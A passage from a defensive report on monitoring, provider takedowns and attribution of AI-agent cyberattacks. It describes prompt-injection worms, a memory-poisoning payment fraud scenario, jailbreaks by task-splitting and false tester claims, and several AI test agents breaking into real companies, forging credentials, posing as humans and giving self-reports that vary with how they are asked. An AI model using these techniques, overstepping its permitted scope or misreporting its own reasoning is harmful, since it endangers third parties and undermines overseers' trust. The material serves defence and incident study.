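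| Memory writes | **No logs from supplier** | Yes, if memory is in files on the laptops | No persistent memory | No persistent memory |
| Tool calls | Actions only, in the SIEM | Commands, on the laptops | Support tickets | Searches of service reports |
| Identity | Employee's account, even when the assistant acts | Developer's account | Chatbot's key; the customer may be anonymous | Yes, if engineers have to log in |

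The self-hosted model has the worst logs, but they are the easiest to fix because Brackwater controls the whole system. A gateway, a server through which requests to models must pass, could collect the prompts sent to both this model and the chatbot. As Wang points out, a gateway can record only the traffic that goes through it. It would miss a coding agent's work on a laptop and all traffic from supplier A's assistant.

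Supplier A is the hardest problem, since a mail assistant is where a worm like Morris II would spread. As a partial substitute for supplier A's help, Brackwater's team could compare incoming and outgoing messages on its own mail server. This would catch a long passage that arrived in one email and left in several replies, but it wouldn't show which old emails the assistant had retrieved or what it had saved in memory. To see those records, Brackwater would need a new clause in its contract or a different supplier.

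### Cost, privacy and retention

Adding telemetry to each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the steps: finding suitable places in the code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and updating it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is trying out AI agents that do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. That may reduce the time needed, but a company like Brackwater has no team to do the work by hand or to review what the agents produce.

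Storage is a bigger problem for some services than for others. If each of a million mail prompts includes 20 old emails of two kilobytes, the total is about 40 gigabytes, which is cheap to store, though a SIEM supplier may charge a lot to search it. Coding agents are worse because they may resend a task's whole history to the model at every step. The six agencies warn that agent logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret. A sensible response is to start by logging tool calls, memory writes and changes to rules files. These records are small, and they would have shown both AgentWorm and the cross-framework worm saving copies of themselves.

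The privacy objection is harder to answer. Employees type things into an assistant that they would never put in a report, and customers describe their problems to a chatbot. A single database of all this would be a valuable target for the same attackers that monitoring is meant to detect. The logs may also spread a prompt injection if the security team reads them with an AI tool that follows the instructions in them.

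A company can match text without keeping all of it by converting short runs of words into hashes and comparing the hashes between services. A secret key would keep outsiders from easily guessing the words. Investigators would open the full text only after an alert and with a second person's approval. Light rewording would defeat many of these matches, so the company gives up some detection in exchange for privacy. I don't expect this to satisfy every works council or regulator, but it is much easier to defend than permanent access to everyone's prompts.

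Deleting prompts too early can make an attack harder to trace. Suppose Brackwater deletes prompts after 30 days and an agent acts on an injected memory after 45. The team would see the harmful action but not the email that caused it. Brackwater could still delete ordinary prompts on schedule if it kept the source, hash and trace number of each memory entry for as long as the entry exists. It would then know where the instruction came from, even if the original wording was gone.

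### A test across different suppliers

The published results come from one mail assistant that researchers wrote and one open-source agent framework. A useful test would connect commercial services from at least three suppliers, with the suppliers' permission and the services' normal controls switched on, and run real or realistic office traffic through them.

The testers would add harmless self-replicating instructions at a rate of about 10 per million messages. Some would copy themselves exactly, some would survive in reworded form, some would spread by link, and some would stay dormant in memory for several weeks. One security team would have only the alerts that established practice provides, while another would also have the AI-layer records. Neither would know when the instructions were coming. A third team, which knew how the detectors worked, would try to evade them.

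The test would mainly measure how many services each instruction reached before someone noticed, how many false alarms each team had to check, and how long the checks took. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 messages, it would have to process about 300,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Cohen and colleagues' main test had about 1,500 harmless messages.

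If the team with the extra records usually stopped an instruction at its first or second service, and raised at most a few dozen false alarms a day, the case for monitoring the AI layer would be strong. If that team found the instructions only after they had spread widely, or the conventional team found them just as quickly, Brackwater would do better to spend the money on permissions and patching. The test should also repeat the comparison without any records that a supplier normally withholds, since most customers wouldn't have them.

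## The case for detection and cut-off by model providers

Brackwater's suppliers already have the prompts it can't get from them on their servers, along with their other customers' prompts. Supporters of the third view argue that defenders should look for attacks there. An attacker who spreads an attack over 200 companies may stay below each company's alert threshold, but if all the agents run on one provider's model, that provider handles the whole campaign. Within an hour, it might receive questions from one account about a pump manufacturer's portal, a bank's login page and a ministry's mail server, while each of those organisations has only its own log. Closing the account would also protect targets that have no security team.

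The provider sees only what passes through the model, though. If an agent writes a script that tries 12,000 passwords, the provider sees the script and any results the agent reads, but not the sign-in attempts.

### From a suspicious request to a warning

Providers usually start with classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of misuse. In May 2026, Google listed classifiers, protections inside the model and the closing of malicious accounts among its defences for Gemini. Providers also get leads from others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions partners and public sources, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation that the company found through a tip from outside investigators.

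A provider can seldom tell from a single request whether a user is malicious, because authorised testers ask for the same scans and scripts as criminals. It therefore looks for related activity, such as accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or instructions. Anthropic found that the operators of some influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) had reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a much larger operation built around a supposed think tank. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts.

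Human investigators read the activity to work out what the users were doing. If they conclude it was an attack, the provider bans the accounts. If the attacker used a stolen API key, the provider can revoke the key. The provider can also identify targets from the prompts and warn them, and use what it has learned to improve its classifiers.

A classifier can block a request almost at once, but a strict one will also stop a paid security tester in the middle of a job. Investigators should make fewer of these mistakes, but they take much longer.

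### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best example for supporters of detection and cut-off. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

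Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so it is only rough. It is also a poor measure of who mattered more, because nothing happened to an organisation until a person had entered it as a target.

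The group got around Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests. Its framework also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so a classifier judging one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. The detection is good evidence for the provider's advantage, because no victim had the whole sequence of requests. But the disguise had already worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

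Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Ten days may be reasonable for an investigation with 30 targets, but it is very slow compared with an ARTEX intrusion that gains administrator access in under three hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before mid-September, or when each victim was notified. A warning on the first day might have let a victim change its passwords before the group stole much data, while one on the tenth might have helped mainly with the clean-up.

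Part of the delay may have been unavoidable. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. If a provider warned every organisation named in such a transcript, it would alarm some that had not been breached.

#### Too few indicators

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. An organisation outside the 30 could read how the attack worked, but had no internet address, domain name or file hash to search for in its logs. Outsiders also had little evidence against which to check Anthropic's account. Hashes would probably not have helped much, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools that legitimate testers also use. Addresses would have been more useful, at least for a while.

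Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its September 2026 report includes attackers' internet addresses, domains and other indicators for several groups. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some indicators may have been many months old when Anthropic published them. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, so they may have had the indicators sooner.

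### What providers shut down in 2026

In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. The analysis included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the total number of bans was higher. A count of bans doesn't show how many attackers were behind the accounts, or how many came back with new ones.

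One group in Anthropic's September report, GTG-20006, matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Blocking one version of such malware gains a victim very little time. The best argument for acting at the provider may be that closing the account stops the attacker from producing the next version, at least until it finds another model.

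Microsoft had already described part of that campaign in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers had compromised companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used the networks to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic cites Microsoft for the method of theft and delivery, and doesn't mention any accounts that Microsoft disabled. The two companies seem to have seen different parts of one operation, since Microsoft described what reached the victims and Anthropic described what the attackers asked a model to build.

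OpenAI's most recent reports concern propaganda, not malware. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign that used a fake research organisation and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI banned accounts linked to both. These cases show that OpenAI can trace a network of accounts. However, an influence campaign may run for months, so the cases are weak evidence that OpenAI could stop an intrusion that takes an afternoon.

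Google (2026) disabled accounts linked to malicious activity it reported in February. In May it announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed someone had developed with AI. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a planned large-scale attack. Google is unusually well placed for this work because few other model providers also investigate break-ins to victims' computer systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026) draws on both Gemini and the cases of Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

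#### Google's report of November 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Its main case is a system the researchers named exploit_agent, which Russian-speaking attackers used against French media, entertainment and education websites. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) explains that exploit_agent compares widely used software before and after each security update. It infers the flaw from the change, writes an attack for systems that haven't installed the update, and runs it.

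Google's analysts believe the exploit_agent attack was the first with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion, whereas people chose targets and supervised in the ARTEX campaigns. People still had to build exploit_agent and supply it with API keys, which a provider could revoke. But the system combined leading commercial models with models the attackers hosted themselves, so losing the keys might have weakened it without stopping it. Otto mentions no account closures in the case.

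The same report also suggests, more generally, that defenders have little time. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-day flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to AI.

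### When the account belongs to a victim

Many attackers use other people's accounts. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who stole a company's AI key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software searched public files for keys and rotated between them, so the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic.

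Anthropic says that a stolen key gives an attacker something to sell, free computing power and cover. The cover is the most serious problem for detection and cut-off by providers, because it weakens their main advantage. One attacker's requests look like those of several unconnected companies, and the provider has to notice that a familiar customer has started to behave strangely.

If someone stole the key to Brackwater's chatbot, supplier C could revoke it and stop the attacker's requests at once, but this would also switch off the chatbot. Brackwater could make the decision to revoke a key easier by using a separate key for each service and telling supplier C what normal use looks like. For example, if a key had only been used for questions about pumps, a request to analyse a retailer's login page would be suspicious.

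Self-replicating prompts cause a similar problem. The attacker may have no account to ban, and every account that carries the prompt belongs to a victim, so the supplier would have to filter the text or pause automatic replies. Supplier A is still probably the only party that could see such an outbreak early, because it processes mail for many companies. It could notice the same strange passage entering and leaving assistants at 40 of them, long before any one customer saw a pattern. None of these published takedowns involved a self-replicating prompt, so it is unknown how well a supplier would detect and contain one.

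### Attacks that no provider can see whole

The main objection is that attackers can choose a model whose provider doesn't monitor use, or one with no provider. A ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect an attacker who used only Chinese models like DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI found most often on attackers' ARTEX systems.

The FBI's finding leaves open whether anyone besides the attacker could have seen the requests. DeepSeek is both a company and a family of models, so the requests could have gone to DeepSeek's own service, to another company that hosts the model, or to the attacker's own hardware. In the first two cases, the company running the model handles the prompts and could close the attacker's account. The models' low price was part of their appeal, which perhaps suggests that many attackers pay a host for each request. But a host may have little reason to look for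 misuse, and a Chinese host may not respond to an American agency or a British victim.

An open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, like the one behind the laboratory network worm, leaves no host to ask.

Attackers can also divide the work among providers. Anthropic describes a criminal group, GTG-50020, that stole keys for several providers from one AI company. For some of its attacks, the group used an open-source testing platform behind a local gateway. With such a setup, one provider might see only code analysis that resembles ordinary maintenance, while another receives a request to summarise a list of accounts. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude.

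Supporters can reply that attackers still want the best hosted models. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with the stated goal of accessing a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but didn't get access. Criminals also run a market in stolen keys, which would hardly exist if free models were always good enough. If a ban forces an attacker onto a weaker model, intrusions may take longer and fail more often, giving conventional defences more time to work. This argument has limits, because in the ARTEX cases cheap models were good enough to exploit weak passwords and forgotten portals.

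### How providers warn each other

If Anthropic bans an attacker who then opens an account with OpenAI, a quick message from Anthropic could save OpenAI the whole investigation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the main arrangement for sharing this kind of information, a voluntary agreement from March 2025. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

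The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that members may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting misuse or preparing for incidents.

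These categories focus on attacks against models. Using a stolen key fits easily because it is unauthorised access. It is less clear that the categories cover a criminal who pays for an account and sends ordinary-looking requests about a bank's website, although the bank is in just as much danger.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. It gives no figures for warnings about particular attackers or how quickly members passed them on. The Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which matters because DeepSeek and the many smaller companies that host open-weight models aren't members.

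Governments have tried to build wider channels for sharing information. CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency does with it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Such centres already serve industries like water and finance. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials didn't want to duplicate what companies already had.

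In July, the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This should help hospitals and power companies patch sooner, but sharing vulnerabilities is different from telling another model provider which account belongs to an attacker.

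### Objections about privacy and competition

A provider has to scan every user's prompts to find the few attackers. Supporters reply that the provider's computers process this text anyway, and that investigators need to read only what a classifier has flagged. This is a fair answer for most users, but the flagged requests will include those of authorised security testers, whose prompts may contain details of their clients' unpatched weaknesses.

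Investigators can also learn a great deal about a person. In one espionage case, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew where one of them had interned and was interviewing for a job. Few people will object when the subject is a spy, but the same methods would work on a journalist, and an outsider can't easily check whom a provider has chosen to investigate. Providers could reduce the risk by limiting how long they keep prompts, recording each time an employee opens a conversation, and sharing an attacker's addresses and methods with other companies instead of whole transcripts.

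The competition objection is that rivals could use shared information about customers to win business or shut someone out of the market. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacle a myth, because US agencies have maintained for more than two decades that legitimately sharing cybersecurity information doesn't violate antitrust law. The Forum's limits on use are also meant to keep its members within that law.

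Neither reply deals with mistaken bans. If providers copied each other's lists, a testing firm banned by mistake at one could lose access to every major model on the same day. It would be safer for providers to share the evidence, decide separately, and let the customer appeal, but this may be too slow to stop a fast intrusion.

The Internet Governance Project objects to the government clearinghouse proposed in a 2026 executive order. It argues that the clearinghouse would expand state control over AI, and that existing government systems fail to deliver useful information in time. The Frontier Model Forum's narrower concern is that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties.

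### The figures that would settle it

The share of all attacks that providers stop in time is the product of three numbers: *h*, the share of attacks that use a hosted model whose provider monitors it; *d*, the share of those attacks that the provider detects; and *t*, the share of detected attacks in which the provider cuts off the attacker or warns the victim before serious harm.

If *h* were 60% and the other two shares were each 50%, the result would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Perfect detection and instant warnings would raise it only to 60%. If *h* were 20%, even a perfect provider would leave 80% of attacks to other defences. These numbers are illustrative, because no one has measured the three shares across providers. The FBI's ranking of models on ARTEX systems comes closest to measuring *h*, but it doesn't separate hosted models from those on attackers' own machines.

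The formula leaves out the benefit to later victims, which may be larger. CrowdStrike described an ARTEX campaign that lasted 11 days. If a provider had ended it after three days, about 55 organisations would already have been attacked, but about 145 would have been spared. If the attacker had resumed with another model a day later, the ban would have prevented only a day of attacks, on about 18 organisations. How quickly an attacker can recover from a ban therefore matters almost as much as how quickly a provider can impose one.

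Investigators could estimate *h* by recording, for every AI-driven intrusion, which model the attacker used and who hosted it. They often won't be able to tell from the victim's systems, so hosts would have to help, and any unresolved cases should be recorded as unknown. For each campaign, providers could publish when the misuse began, when they detected it, when they banned the attacker and when they notified each victim. If most attacks used monitored models and victims usually heard within an hour or two, Brackwater should make provider action central to its plans. If notices typically took ten days, Brackwater should still want its suppliers to look for attackers, but it couldn't count on a warning in time to save its own data.

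## Can an attack carried out by AI agents be attributed?

Investigators can often tell that an AI agent carried out an attack without knowing which model it used, let alone who was behind it. Attribution involves five separate questions, and different organisations hold the evidence for each.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Commands, file names, timing, leftover tools | The victim |
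| Which model drove it? | Prompts and outputs, model keys left in code | The company hosting the model, or only the attacker if they host it themselves |
| Whose account or machine ran it? | Internet addresses, sign-ins, billing records | Cloud, internet and model providers |
| Who gave the instruction? | Prompts, private messages, seized computers | Model providers and police |
| Who sponsored that person? | Payments, choice of targets, secret intelligence | Governments and a few large security firms |

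The victim usually has good evidence only about the software, and answering one question about who or what was responsible may not help answer the next. When criminals used a company's stolen AI key to attack other organisations, Anthropic could see the model and the account, but the account belonged to the company, which was itself a victim. Evidence about the software can also be ambiguous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a hijacked model, a poisoned memory and a malicious add-on can all leave the same trace of tool use, although investigators need different evidence to prove each.

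### Traces of agents and of model-written code

The way agents work is the easiest sign to spot. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026, the company recognised an agent framework within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with command channels that moved automatically between public services. The company thought the framework was built on a security research tool, but it didn't know which model was involved.

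Habits like these reveal little about who the attacker is, because very different attackers use the same free tools. Chinese state groups used ARTEX, and so did thieves targeting South Korean financial institutions. An exposed ARTEX console is a somewhat better lead because it gives investigators a server to ask about, but someone may have rented it under a false name.

Code can also show signs that a model wrote it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) covers a script that the security firm Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June. The script collected lists of users, computers and groups from a company's Windows network. Its title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", suggests that someone had repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix it. Other signs were a leftover placeholder server name, several fallback methods, and output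 printed in far more colours than it needed.

Huntress was probably right that a model wrote the script. But the style doesn't identify which model, and anyone could imitate that style. It also doesn't show that an agent carried out the attack, since a person can ask a chatbot for a script and run it by hand. The rest of the intrusion was ordinary. The attacker signed in with stolen credentials and took the data out with legitimate cloud tools.

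Model-written code also varies from one run to the next, so it is poor evidence for linking attacks. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis by outside researchers, found that the agents had packed their scripts in hundreds of encoding formats. An analyst who grouped those scripts by style might have attributed them to hundreds of separate attackers.

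Sometimes investigators can only rule out certain models. In May 2026, Google announced an AI-developed zero-day exploit. Fortune (2026) reported that Google said publicly only that the model was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The choice of model is weak evidence of who sponsored an attack, because attackers seem to choose models mainly for ability, price and weak safeguards. Someone who uses DeepSeek could be working for anyone. After Anthropic attributed its 2025 espionage case to the Chinese state, the security blog mbgsec (2025) reasonably asked why Chinese attackers who wanted secrecy would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models, but these same criteria could explain the choice.

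### When the attacker was a test agent

The 2026 cases in which AI developers' test agents entered other companies' systems are unusually useful for studying attribution because the developers eventually said what had happened, which criminals seldom do. Outsiders can therefore compare the victims' guesses with the developers' accounts.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the attack commands they submitted. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

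On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had told the police. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, as most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released and was testing without its usual safeguards.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had worked from a computer belonging to another company's customer, and investigators recovered some of the agents' logs there while stopping the intrusion. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have had mainly its own records.

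OpenAI didn't know it was the source either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems, but staff did not yet connect the activity with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating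 the same incident.

That was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. The matching credentials were much better evidence of the connection than the companies' first accounts, which might not have been enough to establish it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that those accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face.

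Luck also helped, because the alert on 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. It had also missed earlier chances, including on 27 June, when staff traced a network scan to agents in a cybersecurity test and decided the test could continue.

Some of the evidence remained public for more than two months. The agents had used a link-shortening service to store pieces of code, with each link leading to the next. Swarm traces describes more than 80,000 scripts decoded by following these chains. One script scanned Hugging Face's internal network and another referred to OpenAI's internal server, which suggested that the scripts were connected to the attack. Hugging Face confirmed in September that they matched its own evidence. It had known that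 the agents used link shorteners, but not about this set of links.

Other victims waited longer to learn who was responsible. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) collects reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, in May and used public wikis to exchange messages. Outside researchers published both findings only months later. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Its sites already received heavy automated traffic, so it had little reason to single out these agents until someone told it what to look for.

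#### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two they could reach had not noticed the incidents.

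In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or other production data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the third incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. Detecting that the package was harmful did not require knowing that an AI model had uploaded it, or whose model it was.

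Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The July review had covered 141,006 test runs, but its automated search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Anthropic took about seven months to find the attack, despite having the complete record and searching for such incidents.

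The transcripts were very good evidence of what Claude did but weaker evidence of why. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so much on what the model had written about its beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

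Asking Mythos 5 afterwards didn't settle the matter. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. An agent's explanation depends on how the question is asked, so investigators shouldn't treat it as a confession.

These incidents also complicate the question of who gave the instruction, because a person ordered an attack but nobody chose the real victims. Anthropic's staff told Claude to break into a fictional target, said that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could search.

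#### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report that the model had also made changes there. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective, but Meta's first statement did not name the victim. Outsiders couldn't tell from that statement whether the victim had noticed the changes or had wrongly blamed someone else.

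Google's case dates from May, when Gemini used public information and guessed credentials to enter three websites that it took to be part of a test (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Willison adds that Google knew by July but confirmed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that disclosure wasn't warranted because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). That may justify not publishing a report, but an affected company still needs to know whose agent had its password.

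The testing company Irregular ran the misconfigured tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. A victim that traced the connection would probably have reached Irregular or its cloud host first, and would have needed their help to learn which developer's model was involved.

Agents can also make an attack look like the work of humans. Willison describes July tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, and it emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. The attempt failed, but anyone investigating those accounts would naturally have started by looking for two human programmers.

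### A payment at Brackwater

Suppose an attacker wants Brackwater to pay a real supplier's invoice into the wrong bank account.

1. On 2 March, a purchasing clerk receives an email asking for a quote. It contains hidden text, and the clerk's mail assistant saves a false account number for Brackwater's valve supplier in its memory.
2. On 20 April, the real valve supplier sends a reminder about an unpaid invoice. The clerk asks the assistant to summarise it for the developer who maintains the payment software. The assistant adds the false account number.
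3. The developer pastes the summary into a coding agent and asks it to fix the delayed payment. The agent changes the account number and restarts the payment program.
4. The bank sends $40,000 to the attacker's account.

The valve supplier complains in May that it still hasn't been paid. Brackwater's team can work backwards fairly easily at first. The bank has a valid payment order from Brackwater's own software, and the developer's laptop has the coding agent's commands. The developer remembers the summary, which is still in the clerk's sent mail.

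The April reminder, however, contains no account number, so the team doesn't know where the assistant got one. Models sometimes invent details, so the team could easily blame the loss on a mistake and close the case. Supplier A can find the number in the assistant's memory, but the entry doesn't show which email it came from. If supplier A has also deleted its prompts from March, it can't trace the number any further.

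Any suspicion of fraud would probably fall on the wrong people first. The valve supplier triggered the payment by sending an honest request for money, and the developer's account carried it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the person who triggers a planted instruction may not be the one who planted it.

The account number offers a way around the gap. The attacker needed it to stay the same, so the team can search every mailbox for it and may find the March email. The sender's mail provider and the receiving bank can then tell the police who opened the email and bank accounts. This could lead to the attacker or to someone whose identity the attacker used. Either way, the police would probably learn more about the person from the bank's records than from any AI log.

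### Agent identifiers and signed action records

There are two common proposals for making such chains easier to follow. An agent identifier is a label for one running agent, linked to the organisation responsible for it. A signed action record is a log entry that other people can check for changes. The software that runs the agent would produce it like this:

1. It records the agent's identifier, the time, the action, and the source of the text that led to it.
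2. It adds a hash of the previous record, which ties the records together in order.
3. It signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If somebody alters a record or removes one from the middle, the hashes no longer match. An attacker could still delete the newest records, so signing doesn't replace a separate copy of the logs.

At Brackwater, a signed record could have linked the false account number to the March email, if supplier A recorded the source of each memory entry. The signature would not have made the payment legitimate, because a hijacked agent would also sign an accurate record of a fraudulent payment.

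The OpenAI incident supports using these measures but not relying on them. Many test agents had used the same credential for a software server, so a sign-in with it couldn't show which agent was responsible. Separate identities would have helped. But the agents also stole one of the server's signing keys and used it to forge administrator credentials. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Agents that can reach the key used to sign records can also sign false ones, so that key needs to be on a separate system that signs only what it has observed itself.

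Identifiers are less reliable between companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their requests through other people's machines, which would probably have removed any label. In some of the other tests, the victim might have learned whom to contact from a label on outgoing traffic. But the label would have had to be on by default, because the testers thought there was no outgoing traffic.

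Criminals who run their own agent frameworks can leave identifiers out. A website could refuse agents without one, but an agent can pose as a person using a browser. Identifiers also reduce privacy if every website can recognise the same agent and build a history of what its user does. A better design would show each website a different label and let the agent's provider reveal the owner only after an incident, though someone would have to decide what counts as an incident.

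The proposals seem most useful for accidents and for business agents that an attacker has hijacked, so their value depends on how common such incidents are. Investigators could estimate this by reviewing solved cases and counting those in which the agent belonged to an organisation that would plausibly have used identifiers. If nearly all attacks came from criminals' own servers, the count would be low and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

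A staged exercise could measure how much identifiers and signed records help in the remaining cases. Two teams would investigate the same harmless incidents across several suppliers' services, but only one team would have the identifiers and records. The organisers would measure how long each team took to find the right source and how often it accused the wrong company. Some incidents would involve stolen keys and false labels, because faster answers would be of little use if the team with signed records trusted a forged one.

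### Whether attribution can wait

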